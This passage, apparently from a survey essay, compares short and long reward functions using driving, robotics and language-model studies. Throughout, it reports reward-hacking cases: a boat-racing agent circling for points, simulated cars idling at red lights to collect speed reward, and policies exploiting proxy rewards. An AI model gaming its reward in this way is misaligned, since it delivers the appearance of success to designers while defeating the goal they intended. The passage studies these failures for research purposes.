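| 10,000 | 64 | 21.5 | 21.4 |

With 100 comparisons, the longer reward looks much better than the shorter one but is worse. The typical error in each weight is 0.2, twice the true weight of a minor attribute, so the system puts much of its effort into attributes whose fitted weights are too large or have the wrong sign. Above about 340 comparisons, the longer reward is better.

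Smith and Winkler propose a remedy that doesn't require choosing between the two rewards. The designer combines each estimate with what they expected beforehand, giving noisier estimates less weight. If the designer knows in advance that the minor weights are typically about 0.1 in size and has 100 comparisons, this method multiplies the estimates of those weights by 0.2. The 64-term reward then achieves about 19.9, slightly better than the four-term one. As more data come in, the estimates count for more and the reward approaches the full 21.4. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the designer's prior expectations would come from.

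Defenders of complex rewards can also point out that the four-term reward never gets past 20.0, however many comparisons the designer collects, because it cannot represent what the data show about the other 60 attributes. Liu and colleagues cite work on language models that distinguishes representation error, which comes from a function too limited to express the right answer, from statistical error, which comes from limited data. More data reduces only statistical error. Karwowski and colleagues mention an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the true reward fell less steeply with larger reward models and with more data.

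In this example, the permanent loss from the shorter reward is only about 1.4 points, because the neglected attributes stay at zero. If they could fall as far as in the exponential example, the longer reward could be better even with very little data.

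## Whether a simple reward makes the optimum easier to foresee

Defenders of simple rewards also argue that people can more easily predict, before training, what behaviour a simple reward will produce, and so can reject a bad one before it does any harm. This argument does not depend on simple rewards containing less error, because a large error that the designer foresees may be less dangerous than a small one that nobody notices. Defenders of complex rewards doubt that simple rewards make behaviour easier to predict, and this is the second real disagreement between the two sides.

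Foreseeing an optimum can mean knowing which outcome scores highest, whether only one policy is best, or how the system will get there. A taxi passenger going to the station knows where the trip will end, but may not know which streets the driver will use or whether several routes are equally fast.

### Searching a short reward by hand

A short reward helps a designer most in finding the highest-scoring outcome. If a reward has three pass-or-fail terms, she can check whether she would accept each of the 8 combinations, whereas eight terms give 256. For some readable rewards, she doesn't have to list the combinations. A weighted sum of attributes is highest somewhere on the edge of what the environment allows. A reward written as a tree of tests is highest in one of its branches, so she can look for behaviour that barely passes the tests on that branch.

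A designer also needs to know less about the environment to predict the optimum of a single term. In the earlier example of comfort and progress, the car could have at most 10 units of comfort and lost 2 of them for each unit of progress. A car rewarded only for progress gives up all its comfort, and it would do the same if it lost 1.5 or 3 units instead. Suppose the designer adds comfort to the reward at half the weight of progress. If the car loses 1.9 units of comfort per unit of progress, the best policy is all progress, which scores 5.26 against 5 for all comfort. If it loses 2.1, the best policy is all comfort, which scores 5 against 4.76 for all progress. A designer who knows only that the loss is within 5 per cent of 2 units can't predict which of these opposite behaviours training will favour.

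The weight in this example is close to the point where the optimum switches, and at most other weights a rough estimate would be enough. But each added term introduces more exchange rates that the designer has to know to predict the optimum. The one-term reward's optimum is easy to predict here, and it is bad for passengers. That prediction is useful only if somebody looks at it and changes the reward.

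### Ties and the route to the goal

Suppose a robot has to cross a floor of 25 tiles, five by five, from the top left corner to the bottom right. It moves one tile at a time and earns reward only for arriving quickly. The shortest route takes eight moves, four to the right and four down, in any order, so the number of shortest paths is

$$\binom{8}{4}=70.$$

They all score the same. Now put a vase on the centre tile. A shortest path through the centre makes two moves right and two down before reaching it, and the same again afterwards, which gives

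$$\binom{4}{2}\times\binom{4}{2}=36$$

such paths. Anyone can foresee that the robot will arrive after eight moves, but nobody can tell from the reward whether the vase will survive.

Whether the robot hits the vase depends on how it chooses among the 70 paths, all of which are optimal under the same reward. If it picks each path with equal probability, it hits the vase 51 per cent of the time. If it tosses a coin between right and down whenever both are open, it hits the vase 37.5 per cent of the time. If it always goes right when it can, it travels along two walls and never touches the vase.

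Penalising the robot for crossing the centre leaves 34 best paths, none of which goes near enough to break the vase. The penalty can be of any size, because the robot loses no time by avoiding the tile. Other terms narrow the choice further:

| Reward | Best paths | Best paths that cross the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving quickly | 70 | 36 |
| Arriving quickly, with a penalty on the centre tile | 34 | 0 |
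| Arriving quickly, with a small penalty for each turn | 2 | 0 |
| The same penalty for turns, and one for starting downwards | 1 | 0 |

Added terms can therefore make behaviour easier to predict. In this case, the shortest reward leaves the most behaviour unspecified, although defenders of simple rewards usually see extra terms as sources of surprise.

More predictable behaviour isn't necessarily safer, though. The penalty for turns protects a vase in the centre only by luck. A vase in the middle of the top row lies on 15 of the 70 shortest paths (21 per cent), but on one of the two paths with a single turn. If the vase stood in a doorway and the robot needed two extra moves to avoid it, a penalty on that tile would have to outweigh the delay, so the designer would again have to choose the right weight.

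Ties between policies do no harm if the designer is indifferent between them. But a short reward often ties policies that she values differently, and every simplification does so by definition.

### Readable rewards with unexpected optima

A chess program rewarded only for winning has a reward that is easy to understand, but nobody even knows whether perfect play from the opening position leads to a win or a draw. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that finding the best policy is often impossible in complex environments and typically infeasible for robots.

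Chess only slightly weakens the case for simple rewards, because a designer who wants a program to win will usually accept any legal way of winning. The boat-racing agent is a stronger counterexample, because its designers misjudged which outcome would score highest.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

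The scoring rule was easy to read, but circling outscored racing because of the layout and timing of the targets. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and a boat that races normally hits 60 of them in 240 seconds, which earns 6,000 points. If the lagoon's three targets reappear every 10 seconds, circling for the same time earns 7,200. If they take 13 seconds, circling earns about 5,500, and racing is better. These figures are invented, but they show how the optimum can depend on a timer that isn't part of the reward. The agent found the circling strategy by trial and error. A designer could easily have done this calculation, but she would first have had to think of the lagoon.

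Both sides can cite this case. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, so the fault was a harmful added term. In OpenAI's account, the score did not directly reward progress, so the fault was an omission. On either reading, a reward simple enough to explain in one sentence had an optimum that its users did not expect.

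### What a restricted reward cannot express

Designers can make a reward easier to read by restricting its form, but the restricted form can't express some preferences. A reward that rises or falls in proportion to speed is highest at top speed or at a standstill, so no weight can make 50 kilometres an hour the best speed. The designer has to add another term, such as a penalty that grows as the speed moves away from 50.

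Even the standard form of reward function is restricted. It is Markov, meaning that each reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. For each definition, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that captures them.

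One of their smallest examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. Picture a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and can either play music or stay silent in each. Its owner wants music in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. Let $a$ be the total reward the robot gains by playing music in the first room instead of staying silent there, and let $b$ be the same for the second room. Compared with silence in both rooms, the policies are worth

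$$0\ \text{(silence)},\qquad a\ \text{or}\ b\ \text{(one room)},\qquad a+b\ \text{(both rooms)}.$$

Music in either room alone must get a higher reward than silence, so $a$ and $b$ must both be positive. But then $a+b$ is larger than either, and the robot plays music in both rooms. This is true no matter how many terms the designer uses to build $a$ and $b$.

Another of the two-state examples is less troubling because, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, it requires one policy to score above another that differs only in a state neither policy reaches. A more natural example is a robot on a grid that should keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A Markov reward based on the robot's position cannot single out the four acceptable policies, because it ignores the previous move.

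Designers can get around these limits by making the state or the reward more complex. They can add the previous move, or a record of where the music has played, to the description of the state. They can also score behaviour with several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several dimensions can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. In the music example, one number could count the rooms with music and another the silent rooms, and the owner would accept any policy that scores at least 1 on both.

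To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the environments, some sets were impossible to express, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The results come from artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a real designer would meet the problem.

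Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method to construct a suitable reward or show that none exists. Since value is linear in the visit counts, each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard software can solve a large set of these. The method requires that rewards can take any numerical value. A reward that draws few distinctions is easy to read, but the right one may be very hard to find. When Abel and colleagues limited the reward to a finite list of values, a version of the problem became NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

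They tested the method on a small grid with a flag, a fire and a wall, where the agent slips to one side on 35 per cent of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent tries to move at right angles to its direction of travel and makes progress by slipping. The usual reward for this grid is 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire. Over 50 runs, agents trained on the usual reward came close to the acceptable policies but did not match them, because that reward makes different policies optimal. Agents trained on the constructed reward did match them, and learned faster. However, the constructed reward contained far more information about the desired behaviour, which somebody had to supply.

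### Risk, balance and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate study three kinds of preference that are easy to express in words. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, while Abel and colleagues' simplest definition requires only that the right policies rank highest. Every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state has some reward that makes it optimal. But training often stops short of the optimum, so the ranking of the other policies affects what the designer gets.

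Their first result concerns multiple objectives. Suppose a designer judges a car by the worse of its comfort and progress scores. One policy scores 10 for comfort and 0 for progress, another scores 0 and 10, and a third behaves like each of them half the time and scores 5 and 5. By the designer's standard, the first two are worth 0 and the third is worth 5. Under any single reward function, however, value is linear in visit counts, so the third policy's value is the average of the other two and can never exceed both.

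Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if some weighted sum of those objectives gives the same ranking. This rules out strict priorities, such as comparing policies on progress only when they are equally safe. It also rules out maximising progress subject to a minimum level of safety, except in degenerate cases. Designers can still combine terms within a single step in ways other than a weighted sum, as Jaeger and colleagues do when they multiply progress by penalty factors, but they cannot apply such a rule to a policy's totals over a whole drive.

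A similar limit applies to attitudes to risk. Someone may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe such a person by a function that grows more slowly as the total rises. With square roots, for example, the certain option is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce totals transformed in this way for every possible sequence of states and actions. It can reproduce them only if the transformation just rescales the totals or adds a constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the system has already received, but a Markov reward does not depend on that.

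The last kind of preference concerns what a system could do, for example that it should always be able to return to its starting point. A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which the system cannot return and penalise each one. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward captures such a preference in every environment, unless the preference doesn't actually depend on what is possible. The robot on the tiled floor needs a separate penalty for the vase partly because an ordinary reward function cannot express a general rule against irreversible actions.

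These limits apply to rewards of any length, so they do not show that eight terms are better than one, except where the extra terms stand in for a preference that the shorter reward could not represent. Because of them, though, a designer who looks only at the terms may expect a balanced or cautious car and get one that sacrifices comfort entirely or gambles.

### Designing rewards that are sparse and informative

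In 2021, Rati Devidze and colleagues tried to get some of the benefits of simplicity without losing control of the optimum, in work that forms part of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their method, a teacher starts with a reward that defines the task and works out its optimal policies and their values. The teacher then designs a new reward for the learner. Policies that are optimal under the new reward should also be optimal under the original. The new reward should also give useful guidance early on and be zero in most places so that people can interpret it.

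To balance the last two properties, Devidze and colleagues have the teacher limit the reward's structure and search for the most informative reward within that limit. They tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid of rooms and on a line where the agent has to pick up a key before reaching the goal. They compared the results with those from the original reward and from potential-based shaping. In some tests, they built the new reward around just one of the policies that were optimal under the original reward. A teacher who did this on the tiled floor could choose a path that spares the vase.

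In a later version, the teacher adjusts the reward as the learner improves. Each reward can still be written in a readable form, such as a small tree, but anyone who wants to predict the whole course of training has to follow a series of them.

The method's main drawback for foresight is that the teacher must already know an optimal policy. It can turn known good behaviour into a readable reward that teaches that behaviour. It would not have helped OpenAI's researchers foresee what happened in the lagoon, because they had not computed the optimum for the game's score.

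### Whether people predict better from simpler rewards

Experiments can also measure how well people foresee behaviour. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four such tests, using the number of features in a reward as a measure of its complexity. They warned that people who know every feature and its weight may still be unable to work out the best plan. Two of the tests therefore cover which features matter and how much, while the other two require people to pick out or produce the best behaviour.

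The closest test of the claim is *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which compared ways of explaining rewards of different complexity. Rewards with more features were associated with a higher mental workload and a poorer understanding of the reward, which supports the case for simple rewards. But telling people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, so the more complex rewards could still be explained.

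"Understanding" may also partly mean remembering the list of features. Sanneman and Shah's proposed scoring rule for knowledge of features requires people to put each pair of weights in the right order. A longer reward therefore gives people more chances to be wrong, even if they can predict the robot's behaviour well. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) analysed several measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches a robot's, and found that the measures separated into two components, one for features and weights and the other for behaviour. A finding about how well people know the features and weights therefore may not hold for how well they know the behaviour.

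Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked participants to draw the best path from a start to a goal on a five-by-five grid whose tiles had rewards between −1 and 1. Participants saw a coloured map that grouped the tiles into one to eight regions, but not the exact rewards. Some maps grouped tiles with similar rewards, while others grouped them by row or column and so could be just as detailed but less informative.

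The analysis included 45 of the 51 people who completed the grid task. People's paths were worse when the map conveyed the rewards less accurately, with a rank correlation of −0.68 on a grid of random rewards and −0.63 on a grid where reward fell steadily with distance from one tile. More detailed maps were associated with more mental effort on the random grid (0.53), but the correlation on the regular grid was weak and could have been due to chance (0.23). In a second task that used colours instead of positions (completed by 47 people), map accuracy was not significantly related to how well people planned.

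These results are about simplifying the description of a reward, not the reward itself. If anything, they are a reason not to summarise a complex reward to make it look predictable, because people then plan for the summary instead of the actual reward. The regular grid has a much simpler reward than the random one, but the analysis examined how the maps affected people, not which grid they found easier to predict.

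In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked 124 people without AI training to predict a trained agent's choices in a strategy game. The agent's reward had six components, such as damaging an enemy fort or losing a friendly one. At each of 14 points, participants guessed which of four areas the agent would attack, and then saw what it did. One group saw only the game and its score. The others also saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected, maps of what influenced its estimates, or both.

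People who saw both gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than people who saw neither. Only people who saw the bars noticed that the agent was irrationally averse to penalties for attacking its own side. But the explanations did not reliably improve prediction. At three of the 14 points, the group with the most information did worst and the group with the least did best, and some participants complained of having too much to consider. At four other points, at least three quarters of the group without explanations predicted correctly. When the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, none of the four groups did better than chance.

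The agent had the same six-part reward throughout, so the experiment does not show whether a two-part reward would have made its behavior easier to predict. None of these studies trained systems on shorter and longer rewards for the same task and asked people beforehand what each system would learn to do. Such a test would also need to include environments that people do not know well, since the designers of the boat-racing agent understood the score but were still surprised by the lagoon.

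## Evidence from driving and robotics

Several groups have trained simulated cars on different reward functions and measured how well they drove. These experiments address the question more directly than studies of what people can predict, but each comparison changed more than the number of terms in the reward.

### One source of reward against a sum

The first driving rewards were very simple. Jaeger and colleagues recount that early systems earned reward for forward speed, and the drive ended at the first infraction. This worked only on roads without other traffic. For busier roads, designers switched to sums of rewards that gave the car more guidance. A popular example is the reward for Roach, a driving system from 2021, which adds up scores for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and direction. Hand-written driving rules calculate these desired values at every step.

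Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with their own, CaRL, which rewards a car only for completing its route, while penalties reduce that reward or end the drive. They trained cars with each reward in the CARLA simulator and tested them on 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that drops with each infraction, so a perfect score is 100.

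| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

A mini-batch is the set of recorded steps that the learning algorithm averages over for each update. At the usual size of 256, CaRL did worse than the Roach reward, which fits the objection that simple rewards give a learner too little guidance. At 1,024, CaRL did better. Cars training on the Roach reward stayed parked on many routes, because a parked car can score well for position and direction. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer.

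Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth out randomness that might otherwise help a learner escape such a trap. The cars may also have needed more rounds of updates. The larger mini-batch came from collecting four times as much experience before each round, so the same total experience allowed only a quarter as many rounds. However, CaRL's score still rose with the same reduction in rounds.

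With each reward at its better mini-batch size, CaRL leads by only 38 to 34, and scores varied between training runs by about 3 points for CaRL and 7 for the other reward. CaRL's larger advantage is that it works with big mini-batches, which let many simulators collect experience in parallel. With 300 million steps of experience and a mini-batch of 16,384, it scored 64, up from 31 for the same design with 10 million steps.

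The original Roach system scored 22 on these routes. It had a thirtieth of the data, older training settings and a narrower view of the road, so the reward alone can't account for the 42-point gap. Jaeger and colleagues did not report training with the Roach reward for 300 million steps. They also tested a planner that used hand-written rules and inside information about the staged hazards, and it scored 73.

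The cars that waited at green lights were exploiting the Roach reward. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full reward for speed. If the lights are red for 50 seconds of every minute, a car that never moves earns the full speed reward five sixths of the time, with no risk of a crash. In runs where the cars no longer waited at green lights, they still slowed down as they approached one, presumably to improve their chances of catching the next red light.

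### Why CaRL does not isolate the number of terms

In CaRL, six events end the drive: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. Five factors reduce the reward when the car leaves its permitted lanes, drifts from the centre of a lane, speeds, comes close to a collision, or breaks any of six comfort limits. If each of these penalties counts as a term, CaRL's reward is not obviously shorter than the Roach reward.

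The more important difference is that the terms are multiplied. Suppose a car completes 0.1 per cent of its route in one step while driving 4 kilometres an hour over the limit and too close to the car ahead. Each offence halves the reward, so the car earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Adding more penalty factors can never raise the reward above 0.1 for that step or 100 for the whole route. Unlike the checkpoint bonus in the racing game, an added penalty therefore cannot create an endless supply of reward.

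A penalty can still contain a term error. Jaeger and colleagues say that a reward should specify what to do, not how to do it, but under CaRL a car earns nothing while it is on a lane marking, so every lane change reduces its reward. They included this penalty because cars trained without it learned to drive but ignored lanes. It still rewards a means rather than an end, which is the kind of reward Knox and colleagues criticised.

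The comfort limits are also very loose. In CARLA, the car can brake at up to 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, before it loses any reward. Jaeger and colleagues had no data on what people would find comfortable in the simulated vehicles, and they acknowledge that the driving might be uncomfortable in a real car. The driving score doesn't measure comfort, so the ride could have become rougher as the score rose from 31 to 64.

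CaRL needed a second source of positive reward when Jaeger and colleagues moved to nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recordings of real traffic. Each nuPlan drive lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route sooner. A car that had finished had no more reward to lose, and the cars learned to drive aggressively and take less care to avoid collisions. They therefore added a bonus for every step the car survives. Survival accounted for 60 of the 100 points available, and progress for the other 40.

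They also trained a version with separate rewards for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and avoiding near-collisions, weighted as in nuPlan's score. In traffic that reacts to the car, the overall score rose from 90.6 to 93.1 and the comfort score from 89 to 97, while the collision score barely changed. This version had twice as much training data, so the new rewards may not explain the whole gain.

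In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same kind of summed reward led to worse driving because cars again got stuck in the habit of not moving. On nuPlan, each car starts at the human driver's recorded speed, which makes that habit easier to break. The same added terms can therefore help or hurt depending on how the simulator starts each drive.

### Three terms against a longer list

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, came closer to varying the length of a reward. They trained two policies with the same network design, each with a different reward, for 100 billion steps of self-play, in which copies of the policy controlled all the cars in a scene. The shorter reward has terms only for reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The longer one also covers comfort, alignment with the lane, distance from its centre, forward speed, reversing and time.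 It includes nearly all the terms in the reward for GigaFlow, a large self-play system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025).

Cars trained with the shorter reward caused almost no collisions in traffic made up of copies of themselves. Their collision rate was about ten times higher in traffic that followed simple hand-written rules, and further training did not steadily reduce it. The gap was even wider for cars trained with the longer reward. The extra terms did not prepare the cars for unfamiliar drivers, probably because neither reward changed which drivers they trained with.

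This comparison doesn't isolate the number of terms either, because the longer reward also has six times the weight on collisions and on leaving the road. Its comfort term is also surprisingly strong. Each tenth of a second of acceleration or braking beyond 3 metres per second squared subtracts 0.05 points, while reaching the goal adds 1 point, so two seconds of hard braking would cancel the reward for the entire trip. A crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 4 points, so braking to avoid one usually still gives a higher total.

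Distelzweig and colleagues say the shorter reward needs almost no tuning but ignores comfort and lane alignment. The effect is clear on 1,000 scenes they chose for difficult interactions with other cars. The table compares the policy from the shorter reward with PDM, a planner with hand-written rules, and with a hybrid of the two. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100 and come from tests in traffic that follows simple rules.

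| Planner | Reached the goal | Caused a collision | Comfort | Lane alignment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 24.8 | 1.7 | 90.6 | 94.6 | 24.0 |
| Policy from the three-term reward | 80.2 | 4.0 | 27.9 | 65.8 | 46.7 |
| Hybrid | 66.7 | 0.5 | 45.9 | 77.3 | 48.5 |

The three-term policy reached its goal much more often than PDM, which cannot change lanes, but its ride was far less comfortable. Defenders of complex rewards would expect this, since the reward had no term for comfort and the car could pursue its goal more assertively without one. The table omits the policy trained on the longer reward, so it does not show how much comfort the extra terms would have restored.

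The hybrid can take account of criteria the reward omits without adding them to the reward. PDM drives unless all its plans would fail. When they would, the hybrid takes the eight actions the learned policy rates highest, simulates each for one second and picks the one that scores best on a longer list of criteria, including comfort and lane alignment. The extra criteria affect the choice of action but not the training, so the policy cannot learn to exploit them.

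Distelzweig and colleagues also trained one policy with randomly varying reward weights, so that they could choose the weights after training. Their "cautious" setting put twice as much weight on comfort (gentle driving) as the "normal" setting, with the same collision weight and a much lower target speed. It caused slightly more collisions than the normal setting, which they attribute to hesitation in dense traffic. A designer who raised the comfort weight to make a car safer might therefore cause more collisions.

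They also found that PDM beats the main version of CaRL by 92.1 to 90.6 on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The version of CaRL with added rewards beat PDM, scoring 93.1. They conclude that following the lane and checking for collisions is almost enough to solve these scenes. CaRL's high score there is therefore weak evidence that its reward produces good behaviour in more difficult traffic.

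### A reduced reward that made a trained driver worse

The cars in these experiments learned mostly from scratch. But in *CAR-VLA*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had already learned to imitate human drivers. The model takes in camera images, sometimes writes out its reasoning, and then plans the car's path for the next five seconds. The researchers improved it with reinforcement learning and tested what happened when they left out parts of the reward.

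The most reduced version used a driving score and a check that the output had the right format. The driving score is itself a composite:

$$\text{no collision}\times\text{on the road}\times\frac{5\,(\text{progress})+5\,(\text{time to collision})+2\,(\text{comfort})}{12}.$$

The full reward adds a geometry term, which compares the end of the planned path with where the human driver went, and a term that rewards reasoning resembling reference examples. The overall score in the table comes from a newer version of the test, which has more components.

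| Training | Progress | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.3 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 88.5 |
| Driving score and format | 93.5 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 87.2 |
| With geometry added | 88.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 89.7 |
| With reasoning added | 89.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 90.3 |

Training with the reduced reward increased the model's progress but made it less safe, and its overall score fell below where it started. The reward already included safety terms, so a lack of them can't explain the decline. Putting the table's averages into the driving-score formula gives about 0.89 both before and after this training, because the gain in progress almost exactly offsets the losses in safety. This check is rough, since the two versions of the test measure some components differently, but it suggests that the reward's tradeoff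 between progress and safety caused the decline.

Most of the recovery came from the geometry term, which rewards staying close to a human path. Staying close to that path isn't valuable for its own sake, so the textbook rule of rewarding ends rather than means would exclude the term. The term probably helped by keeping the model near behaviour that was already fairly safe, much as the penalties in *Correlated Proxies* keep a policy near a base policy. Chen and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so differences of a point or less may be partly due to chance.

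### Earlier warnings about driving rewards

In an earlier study, Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxy rewards on systems of differing capability. They varied the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the system's actions and the accuracy of its observations. More capable systems often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some cases their behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold. A reward that seems safe in a small test may therefore fail with a stronger learner, whether it has many terms or few.

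CaRL's improvement with scale is not clearly an exception, because its reward is very similar to the driving score that measured the improvement. Pan and colleagues, in contrast, compared each proxy with a true reward that differed from it in a known way. A fairer test would score CaRL at several scales on something its reward neglects, such as comfort by human standards.

Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they audited with eight simple checks. One check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Most people would prefer the parked car, but a reward that gives many points for progress may rank the crashed car higher.

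By this standard, CaRL also has a flaw, because its reward ranks driving partway and crashing above staying parked. In CARLA, a car that drives half the route perfectly and then crashes earns 50 points and loses 1, while a parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that policies early in training would not learn to avoid driving. The best policy still avoids crashes if it can, because a crash forfeits the points for the rest of the route. The ranking would matter more if training stopped early or if the only alternative to a risky drive was to stay parked.

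In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how designers develop rewards. Designers usually write a reward, train a system, look at its behaviour and adjust the reward until the behaviour improves. Booth and colleagues found that this can overfit the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works poorly with other algorithms or settings. The experts they observed also tended to judge each action in isolation, although a learning system maximises the total reward.

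The experiments with CARLA fit this account. The Roach reward worked acceptably at a mini-batch size of 256 and failed at 1,024. CaRL was also sensitive to mini-batch size, but in the opposite direction. Using a reward with a single positive source therefore does not remove this problem.

Since then, driving researchers have tried several ways to avoid tuning a fixed sum of terms. Jaeger and colleagues removed most of the sources of positive reward. GigaFlow kept a long list of terms but varied their weights during training, so that one policy learned many driving styles. Jaeger and colleagues report that GigaFlow needed a trillion steps of experience to score 93.8 on Val14, while their own version with added rewards scored 93.1 with a billion. GigaFlow also required choosing the range of weights for training and then finding a good setting for the finished policy.

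### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Another approach is to keep the hand-written reward and learn a correction to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method for doing this automatically. It starts from the idea that a proxy may be wrong about only a few situations, so that fixing those takes less data than learning a whole reward from human judgements. The repaired reward is

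$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s'),$$

where $g$ is a neural network that begins at zero and $s'$ is the state that follows the action.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and records examples of its behaviour, along with examples from a reference policy, which might imitate human behaviour. People then say which example they prefer in each pair, and the method updates $g$ to match their choices. If the trained policy has found an exploit, the comparison with ordinary behaviour should reveal it.

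Preferences alone do not determine the correction. Suppose the proxy gives 12 points to a drive that blocks a slip road and 10 to an ordinary drive, but people prefer the ordinary one. Subtracting 3 points from the first drive would put them in the right order, and so would adding 3 to the second. The method favours subtraction, because most known exploits involve a proxy that gives too much reward to bad behaviour. It does so by minimising

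$$L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\overline{\big(g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big)}_{\text{agree}}+\lambda_2\,\overline{g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2}_{\text{disagree}},$$

where $\tau$ is a recorded example, $g(\tau)$ is its total correction and each bar denotes an average. $L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly the repaired reward predicts people's choices. The next part discourages changes to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. The last part discourages changes to the preferred example in the other pairs, which leaves the worse example to absorb the correction. Both $\lambda$ weights shrink over successive rounds, so the method can also raise rewards if the evidence calls for it.

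The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering tasks that also appear in *Correlated Proxies*. In every task, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference. By the end, the method also matched or beat all the alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch and penalising distance from the reference policy. After two rounds of corrections, it was already clearly ahead in three tasks and level with the best alternative in traffic control.

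The closest competing method came from robotics, where Cao and colleagues (2025) also learned a correction to a hand-written reward and reported benefits for robots that handle objects. Their method did less well on these four tasks, where the original proxies lead to very poor behaviour. It compares examples from the trained policy with one another, so people may see only different versions of the same bad behaviour. Adding the new method's formula for $g$ made it as efficient as the new method only in traffic control, so the comparisons with a reference policy seem to matter too.

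A theorem in the same work shows that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences of a particular kind and comparisons that cover everything either policy might do. It rules out a hackable pair only when the trained and reference policies are the only ones considered, so the repaired reward may still contain exploits that neither policy uses.

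The evidence is also limited because a computer generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. So many expert judgements would have cost too much. Each result is an average of only three runs. The repaired reward is harder to read than the original because part of it is now a neural network.

When policies trained for longer on the repaired reward, their true performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task. A designer who plans to optimise a repaired reward harder than before may therefore need to collect more comparisons and repair it again.

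## Evidence from language-model training

The driving experiments compared rewards that differed in more than their number of terms. Language models allow somewhat closer comparisons because developers train them on three very different kinds of reward. These are short fixed rules, such as whether an answer matches a known solution, scores from a reward model, and rubrics, which are lists of written, weighted criteria. A developer can lengthen a rubric by adding readable terms one at a time, so experiments with rubrics come closest to testing what the two sides disagree about.

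### Exact checks

If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can give the model 1 point for matching it and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that training on such checks became practical because they give an unambiguous signal, and cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025.

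A reward of this kind is simple in nearly every sense. It has one or two terms, a short program computes it, and anyone can read it. A confident tone or a long explanation earns nothing by itself, because it doesn't make a wrong number right.

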